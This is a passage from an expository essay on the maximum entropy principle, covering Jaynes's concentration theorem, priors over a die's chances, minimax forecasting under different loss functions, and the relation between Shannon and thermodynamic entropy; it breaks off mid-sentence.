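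The effect appears even with very small numbers. Oikonomou and Grünwald (2015) consider five balls and three bins in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*. The balls can be put in the bins in 243 ways, which give 21 possible sets of frequencies. The six most even sets, in which the bins hold 2, 2 and 1 balls or 3, 1 and 1 in some order, account for 150 of the 243 ways.

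Suppose 1,000 throws of a die averaged 4.5. The record might contain 500 fours and 500 fives, or it might contain 54 ones, 79 twos, 114 threes, 166 fours, 240 fives and 347 sixes. The second set of counts has the same average and matches the Brandeis probabilities as closely as whole numbers allow. About 10³⁹⁴ times as many sequences of throws produce the second set of counts as the first.

### The concentration theorem

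Jaynes made this precise with his concentration theorem. Let ΔH be the maximum entropy that the constraints allow minus the entropy of the frequencies in a sequence of N trials. If each trial has K possible outcomes and the constraints fix m averages, 2NΔH approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − m − 1 degrees of freedom among the sequences that satisfy the constraints. The approximation improves as N grows. The theorem generalizes what Jaynes had noticed by accident in Wolf's data, where NΔH was half of chi-squared.

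For the die, K is 6 and m is 1, which leaves four degrees of freedom. A chi-squared variable with that many degrees of freedom is below 9.49 with probability 0.95. With 1,000 throws, 95 per cent of the sequences that average 4.5 therefore have ΔH below 9.49/2,000, or about 0.005, which puts their entropies between 1.609 and the maximum of 1.614. The six comes up between 327 and 368 times in about 95 per cent of the sequences that average 4.5. The distribution that favours the six and treats the other faces alike has an entropy of 1.498, which is below the maximum by 24 times the limit of 9.49/2,000.

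Seidenfeld objected that such results are asymptotic, whereas real samples are finite. The constraint also can't always hold exactly, since an odd number of throws can never average 4.5. Oikonomou and Grünwald answer both points by allowing a tolerance on the constraint and calculating how large N must be for a given share of sequences to have frequencies within a given distance of the maximum entropy ones. If the tolerance is too large compared with that distance, the sequences may not concentrate near the maximum entropy frequencies.

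Maximum entropy can still give unreasonable probabilities when the sample is small. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, gives the example of two die throws that average 5. Neither throw can have been a one, because the other would have had to be a nine, yet maximum entropy gives a one a probability of about 0.02.

### Unequal starting probabilities

The argument extends to any prior. If trials are independent and outcome i has probability qᵢ, each sequence with frequencies f has probability exp(N Σ fᵢ log qᵢ). Multiplying by the number of such sequences gives

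P(f) ≈ exp(N·H(f) + N Σ fᵢ log qᵢ) = exp(−N·D(f‖q))

Among the frequencies that satisfy a constraint, those closest to q in relative entropy therefore have nearly all the probability. This leads to the conditional limit theorem. If someone learns that the average of a quantity f over N such trials was F, her probabilities for any one of those trials approach the relative entropy update of q as N grows. Van Campenhout and Cover proved a version in 1981, and Csiszár extended it in 1984.

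Suppose the doctor's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for no, partial and complete improvement apply independently to each of N patients. She learns only that their average score was 2. With two patients, the scores must have been 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 2 and 2. These pairs had prior probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.09, so the probability that the first patient had no improvement is 0.10/0.29.

| Probabilities for the first patient | None | Partial | Complete |
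|---|---|---|---|
| 2 patients | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.345 |
| 3 patients | 0.290 | 0.420 | 0.290 |
| 10 patients | 0.331 | 0.338 | 0.331 |
| Limit (relative entropy update) | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |

The doctor gets the first three rows by conditionalising on an ordinary event, so here conditionalisation and the relative entropy update agree in the limit.

Counting outcomes also bears on the dispute over other entropies. Suppose someone tosses two coins together 1,000 times and gets 700 heads with each. Across all the sequences with these totals, the number of tosses in which both coins land heads averages 490, with a standard deviation of about 6.6. Minimising Σp² would predict 450, six standard deviations too low. Caticha points out that alternative entropies fail this kind of comparison with the law of large numbers, and concludes that they should not be used for updating. People who use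 those entropies for strongly correlated systems can reply that counting every sequence equally already assumes that the tosses are independent.

### From the record to the next throw

The conditional limit theorem is about a trial in the record, but Jaynes asked about the next toss of the die. Porta Mana complains that writers on maximum entropy rarely distinguish the two questions, and that most derivations answer only the first. The answers can differ greatly, because a record doesn't change the probabilities for the next trial if the trials are independent with known chances.

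Someone who counts every sequence of throws as equally likely treats the die as fair and the throws as independent. If 1,000 throws then average 4.5, she should conclude that something very improbable happened and still give each face a probability of 1/6 on the next throw. Her assumption leads to the Brandeis probabilities only for a throw picked at random from those 1,000.

She can learn about the next throw only if she is unsure of the die's chances. She then needs a prior over those chances, and sequences with different frequencies will no longer be equally likely beforehand. The concentration theorem can't supply this prior. Seidenfeld proved that no exchangeable prior reproduces the maximum entropy answer exactly for every sample size. Some come close when the sample is large.

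### Priors over the chances

Roy Frieden pointed out in 1985 that other priors over a die's chances lead to different answers to the dice problem. Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, illustrate this with a three-sided die. A friend has thrown it many times and reports an average score of 2. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/3. Treating every set of chances that fits the report as equally probable instead gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for a one, two and three. Neapolitan and Jiang find this answer appealing because the chance of a two could be as high as 1, while the chance of a one or a three can't exceed 0.5.

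Ten throws show where the two answers come from. If they average 2, there are as many ones as threes, which leaves six possible sets of counts:

| Ones, twos, threes | 0, 10, 0 | 1, 8, 1 | 2, 6, 2 | 3, 4, 3 | 4, 2, 4 | 5, 0, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sequences | 1 | 90 | 1,260 | 4,200 | 3,150 | 252 |

If every sequence is equally likely, the expected share of twos in the record is 0.351, and it approaches 1/3 as the record gets longer. If every set of counts is equally likely, as it is under a uniform prior over the chances, the expected share is exactly 0.5. Both calculations use the principle of indifference, the first for sequences and the second for sets of counts.

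Neapolitan and Jiang don't think either choice is less presumptuous in general. They would use maximum entropy for a die from a reputable supplier, and the uniform prior over chances for one from a novelty shop. They represent strong confidence that a die is fair with a prior equivalent to having seen each face 50 times. Conditionalising that prior on a very long run of rolls averaging 2 makes the probability of a two 0.336, close to the maximum entropy answer. Their Bayesian formula gives 0.5 even for this prior, but only because it treats every set of counts with the right average as equally probable, which is true of the uniform prior but not of this one.

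*On an objective basis for the maximum entropy principle* (2015), a reply by Miller and Soleimani, also raises technical concerns about the Bayesian analysis. They argue that results from information theory give 1/3 for each face a stronger objective basis. If those results are about numbers of sequences, they support 1/3 for a throw in the record. For the next throw, maximum entropy agrees with equal weights on sequences only because of the average used in the example. Had the average been 2.5, equal weights would still give a two a probability of 1/3, whereas maximum entropy would give it 0.268.

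Porta Mana works out which prior does lead to maximum entropy for the next throw. Let c be a possible set of chances for the die and q a reference distribution. The prior he uses behaves, for large L, like

exp(−L·D(c‖q))

This prior sets how likely the chances are to be far from q. It is roughly as if someone had thrown a die with chances q a total of L times, then made the new die's chances match the resulting frequencies. With L = 50 and a uniform q, the chance of a six would typically be within about 0.05 of 1/6. If L is large and N is much larger still, the data restrict c to the chances with the observed average, and the prior then concentrates the probability on those closest to q, which gives the relative entropy update. If L is much larger than N, the data hardly matter and the answer stays close to q.

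Another reasonable prior leads elsewhere. Someone may think that to predict how often a face will come up, she needs only that face's own frequency and the number of throws. Her prior must then be proportional to the product of the chances, each raised to some power L. When L is large and N much larger, she should maximise Σ log p instead of H. Here are the results for a three-sided die that averaged 2.5 over an enormous number of throws:

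| Prior over the chances | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−L·D(c‖q)), uniform q, large L | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| Uniform | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| Product of chances to the power L, large L | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.637 |

Porta Mana concludes that maximum entropy is an approximation to one particular Bayesian model and "is not a principle at all". The full model behaves better in small samples. After two throws that average 5, with L = 50, it gives the faces nearly equal probabilities on the next throw, while maximum entropy gives a six a probability of almost 0.48. But the user has to choose L and q, and Porta Mana knows of no intuitive assumption that would single out this prior. One could justify the prior by arguing that it adds the least information, but that repeats Jaynes's original argument and applies it to the choice of prior.

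Maximum entropy also approximates a second model, in which the average of the recorded throws is all you need from them to predict the next one. Porta Mana prefers the first model because the second can't use a new kind of average. Someone who was certain that only the average number of spots mattered would have to ignore the shortage of threes and fours in Wolf's data, however many rolls Wolf recorded.

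### How strongly lower entropies are ruled out

Counting shows that the preference for the maximum depends on N, and Caticha's exp(−D) weights for the allowed distributions lead to the same conclusion without counting. Ignoring the prior he multiplies them by, the weights relative to that of the Brandeis distribution are 0.89 for the distribution that favours the six and treats the other faces alike, and 0.40 for the one confined to fours and fives.

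These preferences are mild, so for a single throw of a die they give little reason to insist on the exact Brandeis figures. For 1,000 independent throws, however, the entropy differences are 1,000 times larger, and the relative weights fall to about 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A gas has so many particles that physicists can usually ignore every distribution except the one with maximum entropy. Caticha uses the weights to extend Einstein's theory of thermodynamic fluctuations to large fluctuations.

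### The safest forecast

The worst-case argument applies to a single throw and needs no prior over chances. Suppose a forecaster announces probabilities pᵢ and loses −log pᵢ when outcome i occurs. This logarithmic loss is zero if she was certain of the outcome and infinite if she had ruled it out. She knows only that a quantity f has expected value F under the real probabilities r.

If she announces the exponential form, pᵢ = exp(−λfᵢ)/Z, her loss on outcome i is λfᵢ + log Z. Her expected loss is then

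Σ rᵢ(λfᵢ + log Z) = λF + log Z

The right-hand side doesn't depend on r, so her expected loss is the same for every distribution that satisfies the constraint. One of these is p itself, for which the expected loss is H(p), so it is H(p) for all of them.

Now suppose she announces some other distribution s. If the real probabilities happen to be p, her expected loss is

−Σ pᵢ log sᵢ = H(p) + D(p‖s)

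which is larger than H(p). Every other announcement therefore has a worse worst case, and p is the minimax choice, the one whose largest possible expected loss is smallest. The information theorist Flemming Topsøe published this result in 1979. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, stress that the forecaster is free to announce a distribution that violates the constraint, and turns out to have no reason to.

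The table shows expected losses for a die with a mean of 4.5. The first three columns each give the loss under one possible true distribution, and the last gives the worst case over all distributions with that mean.

| Announced probabilities | Six favoured, others equal | Four or five only | One or six only | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 |
| Rising in equal steps | 1.711 | 1.505 | 1.942 | 1.942 |
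| Six favoured, others equal | 1.498 | 2.303 | 1.176 | 2.303 |
| 1/6 for each face | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 |

Doyle's *Why maximize entropy?* (1982) gives a version for any prior q, in which the forecaster receives log(pᵢ/qᵢ) instead of losing −log pᵢ. The relative entropy update then guarantees her an expected payment of D(p‖q), and no other announcement guarantees as much. A gambler can earn this payment as growth in the logarithm of her wealth. Suppose a bookmaker pays six times the stake on whichever face comes up, and before every throw she divides all her money among the faces in proportion to the Brandeis probabilities. If the die's expected value is 4.5, the logarithm of her wealth rises by 0.178 per throw on average, whatever else is true of the die.

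Logarithmic loss also arises in data compression, because a code designed for probabilities p uses about −log₂ pᵢ bits for outcome i. The code designed for the maximum entropy distribution therefore has the shortest average length that the constraint alone can guarantee. In both uses, the argument gives a practical reason to choose the maximum entropy distribution, even if that distribution doesn't describe the die correctly.

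This is harder to turn into a reason for belief. A minimax forecaster prepares for an opponent who chooses the die to maximize her loss, and usually there is no such opponent. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should use maximum entropy, but they warn that minimax methods have their own problems and that the conflict with Bayesian updating remains.

### Caution as a norm for belief

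Objective Bayesians hold that strengths of belief should be probabilities, should match what the evidence says about physical probabilities, and should otherwise be sufficiently equivocal between the basic possibilities. Philosophers usually defend these three norms separately, but in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Landes and Williamson (2013) derive them all from the aim of minimising worst-case expected loss. In *Justifying Objective Bayesianism on Predicate Languages* (2015), they extend the approach to languages that can express "all" and "some", and find that worst-case loss can motivate much of the maximum entropy principle there too.

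The worst-case argument gives Jon Williamson a reason to work out beliefs afresh whenever the evidence changes, because the worst case depends on which physical probabilities the current evidence leaves open, not on what the person believed before. For the same reason, the argument has little force for someone who already has a view about which of those probabilities are likely.

Objective Bayesians also disagree about what it means to be equivocal. *Invariant Equivocation* examines a dispute between Williamson and Masterton and shows that Masterton's proposal amounts to adopting the centre of mass of the distributions the evidence allows. For the three-sided die with an average of 2, the centre of mass gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which is the answer Neapolitan and Jiang favoured for the novelty shop.

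A forecaster who announces 1/3 for each face of that die always has an expected logarithmic loss of 1.099. If she announces the centre of mass instead, her expected loss ranges from 0.693 to 1.386 and averages 1.040 over the allowed chances. Announcing 1/3 avoids the worst case but has a higher average loss, so a forecaster who minds losses only in proportion to their size has no reason to prefer it.

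### Other ways of measuring loss

The worst-case argument leads to maximum entropy only because the loss is logarithmic. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under broad conditions, every loss function has its own entropy, which is the lowest expected loss achievable by someone who knows the real probabilities. Maximising that entropy is then the main step towards finding the minimax choice for that loss.

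One common alternative is the Brier score, which meteorologists introduced for weather forecasts. It sums the squared differences between the announced probabilities and the actual result, coded as 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. Its entropy is 1 − Σpᵢ², the rival measure that violated Shannon's grouping condition. For the die with an expected value of 4.5, the minimax choice is therefore the distribution whose probabilities rise in equal steps from face 1 to face 6. Its expected Brier score is 0.776 for every die that fits the constraint, whereas the maximum entropy distribution, which is the minimax choice under logarithmic loss, has a worst case of 0.823.

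Sometimes a forecaster only has to name the face that will come up. Suppose a three-sided die averages 2.4. If she always names three, she may be right as little as 40 per cent of the time. If she names three with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3, she is right 46.7 per cent of the time for every die with that average. The safest policy here is to choose at random, and the probabilities she uses to choose aren't anyone's probabilities for the faces.

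### Updating by squared error

Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew argue for a different way of updating in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2009). They say that people should adopt the beliefs that satisfy the new constraints and have the lowest expected inaccuracy, judged by their old beliefs. They measure inaccuracy by squared error because, in their framework, any other measure leads to epistemic dilemmas.

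In one example, someone sees a person in the distance who must be Paul, Jeff or Taj, and assigns them probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 respectively. Paul and Jeff are men and Taj is a woman. A better look lowers the observer's probability that the person is a man from 5/6 to 1/2.

| | Paul | Jeff | Taj | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.780 |
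| Squared-error rule | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.778 |

(The 2009 draft gives 35/54, or 0.648, for the last figure, which is an arithmetic slip.)

Jeffrey's rule, which the relative entropy update follows here, multiplies the probabilities of Paul and Jeff by the same factor. The squared-error rule subtracts the same amount from each, and sets to zero any probability that would otherwise become negative. Minimising expected inaccuracy gives Jeffrey's rule if one measures inaccuracy by logarithmic loss instead of squared error. The two rules therefore disagree because they use different loss functions, although both can be derived from the aim of being accurate.

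Leitgeb and Pettigrew still recommend conditionalisation when someone learns that an event is true. They treat this as ruling out possibilities, so that errors in the excluded ones no longer count. As a result, under their rule the doctor's probability of partial improvement approaches 0.55 as her probability of a response approaches 1, but jumps to 0.6 if she learns outright that the patient is responding. They accept the jump because they regard the two kinds of evidence as different.

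They count it as a virtue that their rule can raise a probability from zero, which Jeffrey's rule can't do, but it does so too easily. Suppose the list also included Max, a man the observer had ruled out because he was abroad. If a glimpse raised her probability of a man from 5/6 to 0.95, the rule would divide the increase equally among Paul, Jeff and Max, giving Max a probability of 0.039 even though nothing she saw suggests that he has come home.

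The rule also depends on how finely she describes the possibilities. If she distinguishes Jeff with a hat from Jeff without one, and thinks the two equally likely, there are three possibilities for a man instead of two. When the probability of a man falls to 1/2, each of the three loses 1/9, so Paul's probability becomes 0.222 instead of 0.167. Under Jeffrey's rule, Paul's probability is the same whether or not she makes this distinction.

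Leitgeb and Pettigrew's method gives the same answer as Jeffrey's rule if the evidence also requires the probabilities conditional on each alternative to stay fixed, but they see no general argument that it must require this. A defender of relative entropy can answer that the hat and the man abroad provide one, since looking at the stranger gave no information about either.

Choosing between logarithmic loss and the Brier score partly means deciding whether to judge a forecast on the probabilities it gave to outcomes that didn't occur. Suppose one forecaster gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, another gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the first outcome occurs. Both forecasts have the same logarithmic loss, because both gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.5. The first forecast has a lower (better) Brier score, 0.375 compared with 0.5, because it spread the rest of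 its probability more evenly.

Logarithmic loss and the Brier score both always reward a forecaster for announcing the real probabilities when she knows them, contrary to a suggestion by Roger Rosenkrantz, reported by Doyle, that only the logarithm does. With three or more outcomes, the logarithm is the only smooth loss with this property that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. For a gambler or someone designing a code, only that probability affects the result, so logarithmic loss is the right measure. Someone who cares only about accuracy needs a further reason to ignore how the forecaster spread the remaining probability.

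## Physical entropy and the entropy of inference

Physicists had used the word entropy for a measurable property of matter for more than eighty years when Shannon gave the same name to his formula for uncertainty. Jaynes argued that a physicist who calculates the entropy of a gas is applying the maximum entropy rule to the few facts known about it, such as its energy and volume. If so, the success of statistical mechanics is evidence for the rule. Many physicists use the same equations but deny that the entropy of a gas depends on what anyone knows.

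### Clausius, Boltzmann and Gibbs

Rudolf Clausius defined entropy in 1865 through heat and temperature. If a body passes slowly from one equilibrium state to another, each small amount of heat δQ that it takes in at temperature T raises its entropy by

δS = δQ/T

Thermodynamic entropy is the kind that laboratories measure. Melting a gram of ice at 273 kelvin takes about 334 joules, so the water has 334/273, or about 1.22, joules per kelvin more entropy than the ice. Thermodynamic entropy is defined only for bodies in equilibrium, and the definition gives differences in entropy rather than absolute values.

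Ludwig Boltzmann related entropy to counting. A microstate specifies what every particle in a body is doing, whereas a macrostate specifies only a few large-scale quantities. Korbel illustrates this with five throws of a die, where 7,776 possible sequences correspond to only 26 possible averages. Boltzmann's entropy is

S = k log W

where W is the number of microstates in the macrostate and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. For the gram of ice, an increase of 1.22 joules per kelvin means that melting multiplies W by about 14 for every molecule.

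Josiah Willard Gibbs assigned an entropy to a probability distribution over microstates:

S = −k Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The Gibbs entropy is k times the Shannon entropy H(p). A body has a Boltzmann entropy once someone specifies the macroscopic quantities, but it has a Gibbs entropy only relative to a probability distribution.

For large systems in equilibrium, the Boltzmann and Gibbs entropies agree to leading order, as *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) explains. Suppose a crystal contains 1,000 particles that can each have energy 0 or ε, and the total energy is 250ε. There are W ways to choose the 250 particles with energy ε, and the Boltzmann entropy divided by k is log W, which is 558.8. If each particle instead has an independent 1/4 chance of having energy ε, the Gibbs entropy divided by k is 562.3, about 0.6 per cent higher. With 10²³ particles, the difference would be about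 27 out of 5.6 × 10²², which no instrument could detect.

### From expected energy to temperature

Suppose microstate i has energy Eᵢ and someone knows only the expected energy E. The maximum entropy rule then gives the exponential form

pᵢ = exp(−βEᵢ)/Z

where β is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ in the die problem. Physicists call this the canonical distribution. Gibbs had used it long before Jaynes gave it this justification.

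Caticha shows how the multiplier becomes a temperature. The maximum entropy is k log Z + kβE. A small change in the expected energy has two parts:

δE = Σ pᵢ δEᵢ + Σ Eᵢ δpᵢ

The first sum is work, in which the energy levels move while the probabilities stay the same, as when a piston slowly compresses a gas. The second sum is heat, in which probability moves between levels. Differentiating the maximum entropy gives δS = kβ δQ, because the work terms cancel. Comparing this with Clausius's δS = δQ/T gives β = 1/kT.

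Thermodynamic entropy is therefore k times the maximum of H and depends only on the values of the constraints, such as the energy and volume. Caticha warns against calling it "the" entropy of the system, since constraining other quantities would give a different maximum.

Take a single particle with energies 0 and ε, and suppose its expected energy is ε/4. The expected energy is ε times the probability of the upper level, so the particle is in the lower level with probability 3/4 and in the upper one with probability 1/4. With only two levels, the constraint leaves the maximisation nothing to choose, but we still need the multiplier to find the temperature. The ratio of the probabilities gives

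exp(−ε/kT) = 1/3

so ε/kT = log 3 ≈ 1.099, and

S/k = −¾ log ¾ − ¼ log ¼ ≈ 0.562

If heat raises the expected energy from 0.25ε to 0.26ε, S/k rises by 0.0107 to 0.573. Clausius's formula gives the same increase for 0.01ε of heat at the average value of ε/kT over the change.

### Relative entropy as excess free energy

Relative entropy has a physical meaning too. Consider a system in contact with a large body at temperature T, known as a heat bath. Its free energy is F = E − TS, and at equilibrium this equals −kT log Z. Suppose the system has some other distribution p, and give it the entropy kH(p). If e is the equilibrium distribution, then log eᵢ = −Eᵢ/kT − log Z, and so

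kT·D(p‖e) = −kT·H(p) + E(p) + kT log Z = F(p) − F(e)

The system's free energy therefore exceeds its equilibrium value by kT times the relative entropy of p from equilibrium. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* that the second law limits the extractable work to the fall in free energy.

Suppose the two-level particle is equally likely to be in either level, while the bath is still at the temperature where ε/kT = log 3. Then

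D(p‖e) = ½ log(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log(½ ÷ ¼) ≈ 0.144

so its excess free energy is 0.144 kT. An experimenter can extract this much work on average by moving the upper level, for instance with a magnetic field:

- She suddenly lowers the upper level to energy 0. Half the time the particle is in that level and gives up ε, so she gains ε/2 on average, or 0.549 kT.
- She slowly raises the level back to ε while the particle stays in equilibrium with the bath. This costs kT log(3/2), or 0.405 kT, because the particle spends less time in the upper level as the level rises.

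Her net gain is 0.144 kT, and the particle is now in equilibrium. Neither step requires the assumption that the half-and-half state has an entropy, so the agreement is a reason to give it the entropy kH(p).

If she leaves the particle alone, it gives the bath ε/4 of heat on average. The bath's entropy rises by 0.275k and the particle's falls by 0.131k, so the total rises by 0.144k, which equals k·D(p‖e). She can then no longer extract the work.

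### A Shannon entropy without a physical one

Every probability distribution has a Shannon entropy, but few distributions describe a physical state. For the Brandeis die, H is 1.614, and multiplying by k gives 2.2 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This has the right units, but no experiment on the die's heat capacity would find this number, and the multiplier of −0.371 isn't a temperature. A system has a thermodynamic entropy only if a few quantities define a state that experimenters can reproduce. For example, two samples of a gas with the same energy, volume and number of molecules have the same pressure, however they were prepared. The average roll of a die doesn't define such a state, because two dice that both average 4.5 may have little else in common.

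Blumenthal and colleagues accept that S = kH at equilibrium but see "no indication" that it should hold in general out of equilibrium. For small systems in contact with a bath, like the two-level particle, using kH as the nonequilibrium entropy gives a valid second law and correct results about work. This fails for an isolated gas, because H stays constant while the thermodynamic entropy rises as the gas settles into equilibrium.

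### Why energy is the right constraint

The laws of motion, rather than the maximum entropy rule itself, give physicists a reason to constrain the energy instead of some other quantity. A gas in equilibrium doesn't change over time, so its distribution must depend only on quantities that stay constant as the molecules move. Van Enk contrasts energy with the sum of the fourth powers of the molecules' momenta. Someone could in principle measure that sum, but a single collision would change it, so a constraint on it would be out of date almost at once.

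Conservation alone does not single out energy, because if energy is conserved then so is its square. Caticha resolves this by treating the system and the bath together as isolated, with a fixed total energy. If all their joint microstates are equally probable, then the probability that the system is in a particular microstate is proportional to the number of bath microstates with the remaining energy.

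In the crystal with 1,000 particles and a total energy of 250ε, suppose the system is one particle and the bath is the other 999. If the particle is in its lower level, the others have 250ε to share. If it is in its upper level, they have 249ε, and there are exactly one third as many ways to share that. The particle is therefore in the lower level with probability 3/4 and in the upper one with probability 1/4. These are the probabilities in the canonical distribution, but this derivation does not constrain an expected value or maximise anything.

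If the bath is much larger than the system and interacts with it only weakly, the logarithm of the number of bath microstates falls almost in proportion to the energy the system takes. The bath then affects the system only through its temperature, and the expected energy contains all the relevant information. When the bath is small, the canonical distribution can be wrong. For example, if four particles share a total energy of ε, two of them can never both be in the upper level, but the canonical distribution gives this a probability of 1/16.

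Physics also limits the choice of outcomes. Seidenfeld got a different answer for the die by dividing its six faces into fourteen cells, but quantum mechanics determines how to count the states of a gas. In classical physics, Caticha derives the reference density m from the particles' motion. By Liouville's theorem, a region in the space of all positions and momenta may change shape as the particles move, but its volume stays the same. He argues that exact dynamics lose no information, and so requires the entropy to stay constant whatever forces act. The reference density must then be uniform over that space.

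The Brandeis die has no conserved quantity, no bath and no law that fixes how to divide up the outcomes. It is also a small system. Van Enk puts a distribution over the die's possible chances, applies maximum entropy to that distribution, and gets a probability of 0.38 for a six, with a standard deviation of 0.21. In a gas of N molecules, a macroscopic quantity typically fluctuates by about 1/√N of its size, which is about 3 parts in 10¹² for 10²³ molecules. The accuracy of statistical mechanics therefore does not indicate how well the same rule will work on a die.

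### Jaynes's argument for the second law

The second law says that the thermodynamic entropy of an isolated body never falls between one equilibrium state and the next. This seems to conflict with the identification of entropy with −k Σ p log p, because Liouville's theorem implies that exact dynamics leave the Gibbs entropy unchanged. Jaynes answered in 1965 with an argument that uses this constancy. In Caticha's version, it has four steps:

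S(before) = S_G(before) = S_G(after) ≤ S_max(after) = S(after)

The body starts in equilibrium, so its thermodynamic entropy S equals the Gibbs entropy S_G of the canonical distribution. The molecules then move according to the laws of mechanics, which leaves S_G unchanged. When the body reaches its new equilibrium, the distribution carried along by the motion agrees with the new energy and volume. It is only one of many distributions that do, so its entropy can't exceed their maximum, S_max, which is the new thermodynamic entropy.

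Suppose N molecules of gas fill the left half of an insulated box, and someone removes the partition. The gas spreads through the box and its thermodynamic entropy rises by Nk log 2, but the Gibbs entropy of the evolved distribution doesn't rise. Minute correlations between positions and velocities in this distribution still encode the fact that every molecule started on the left. Only about one in 2ᴺ of the microstates with the new volume and the same energy could have come from the left half. The canonical distribution leaves out this history and covers them all.

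Entropy rises in this argument because we replace a detailed distribution with a less detailed one. Caticha acknowledges this, and adds that the argument assumes the gas reaches a new equilibrium but doesn't explain why it does or how long it takes.

The direction of time also comes from outside the argument. Mechanics works equally well in reverse, so one could begin with the present energy and volume, follow the motion backwards, and conclude that entropy was higher in the past. By the same reasoning, someone who found a half-melted ice cube in a glass would infer that it had been more melted an hour ago. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) describes this difficulty for statistical methods in general. Jaynes avoids it by starting with an earlier equilibrium that the experimenter prepared. For the universe as a whole, one solution in the 2020 paper is to apply the reasoning forwards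 from the initial state, which has no past to infer.

### Does entropy fall when someone looks?

In 2004 Shalizi, in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, argued that Bayesians who identify thermodynamic entropy with uncertainty should expect it to fall. He made three assumptions:

- The laws of motion are reversible, so that each microstate has exactly one past and one future.
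- The observer updates by Bayes' rule after each measurement.
- The thermodynamic entropy at any time is the Shannon entropy of the observer's current distribution.

The motion leaves the Shannon entropy unchanged between measurements. A measurement lowers it on average, unless the reading is statistically independent of the microstate. Suppose an observer assigns the two-level particle its equilibrium probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, then reads an instrument that identifies the level correctly 80 per cent of the time.

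| Reading | Probability of reading | New probability of upper level | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lower" | 0.65 | 0.077 | 0.271 |
| "Upper" | 0.35 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Average | | 0.250 | 0.415 |

A surprising reading can make her less certain, but on average H falls from 0.562 to 0.415. If she keeps measuring an isolated system, H will, on average, keep falling or level off. Shalizi remarks that watching a pot closely enough would keep it from boiling.

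Shalizi also argues that his conclusion can't be avoided by maximising entropy again with the new values of the constraints, as Jaynes did in his second-law argument instead of updating by Bayes' rule. He says Jaynes had no right to discard the old values. Because the motion is known, an earlier reading also constrains the present distribution. Imposing both readings leaves a smaller set of distributions to choose from, so the maximum entropy can't be higher than before. He adds that followers of Jaynes do use history when they need it. In a spin-echo experiment, the magnetisation of a sample fades as its nuclei get out of step, and a radio pulse later brings it back. Someone who used only the faded magnetisation would not predict its return.

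Shalizi's own solution is to give up the third assumption. He points out that one can do this and still regard probabilities as degrees of belief.

*Bayesian thermodynamics, measurements and the arrow of time* (2013) objects that a system under repeated measurement isn't closed, so the second law doesn't require its entropy to rise. This matters for the total entropy of the system and observer, since the observer has to store her readings somewhere. Shalizi considers whether the entropy produced by storing them could exceed the reduction from measurement in *Paradox! Stone-Cold Paradox! Get It Before It's Warm!* (2004), a blog post about his argument. He replies that the entropy of the measured system would still fall. That is a fair answer, because a calorimeter inside the system would not record such a fall.

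Bartolotta, Carroll and colleagues (2015), in *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics*, revise the second law to allow for updating on measurements. They use two distributions, p for someone who ignores the measurement and pₘ for someone who updates on it. In their revised law, the change in −Σ pₘ log p over the experiment, plus a generalised measure of the heat that flows out, is never negative on average. However, −Σ pₘ log p is no longer the thermodynamic entropy of the system.

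Followers of Jaynes have a better reply: they never accepted the third assumption. On their account, thermodynamic entropy is the maximum of kH given the present energy, volume and other macroscopic quantities, not the entropy of the best-informed observer's beliefs. That observer can conditionalise on every reading she has ever taken and still calculate S from today's energy and volume, just as someone who knows a person's exact age can still look up the average height for that age group. She therefore doesn't have to forget the past, which Shalizi calls incoherent.

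However, if the canonical distribution doesn't describe her beliefs, she needs a reason to expect its predictions to be as good as those of the distribution that does. Usually they are, because collisions turn the old information into correlations that no ordinary measurement can detect. In the spin-echo experiment they aren't, because the pulse brings the correlations back. The two cases differ in their dynamics, and the principle of maximum entropy doesn't reveal this difference. Shalizi suggests that ignoring history might be a reasonable approximation for someone short of computing time, but notes that this too would depend on how thoroughly the motion mixes the microstates.

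### Can a physical property depend on what someone knows?

Myrvold (2023), in *Two Sciences Called "Thermodynamics"*, describes a puzzle he credits to Shelly Goldstein. An angel tells you the exact state of a system without touching it. Has the system's entropy decreased? Some people find it obvious that it has, and others find the idea absurd.

Jaynes liked to quote the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark that entropy is "an anthropomorphic concept". *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) interprets Jaynes as meaning that entropy refers to human knowledge, and rejects this view. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* calls the subjective interpretation of thermodynamic entropy a fallacy. Shalizi objects in a blog post that, on this view, water boils because he becomes sufficiently ignorant of its molecules, yet it boiled a thousand years ago, when nobody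 knew it had any. He admits that this way of putting the complaint is unfair.

The two-level particle shows what the angel's message changes. If the particle is in equilibrium with a bath, nobody can extract work from it on average. If the angel says that it is in the lower level, its relative entropy from equilibrium becomes log(4/3), and someone with the right equipment can extract 0.288 kT. If the angel says "upper", she can extract kT log 4, or 1.386 kT. The average of these amounts is

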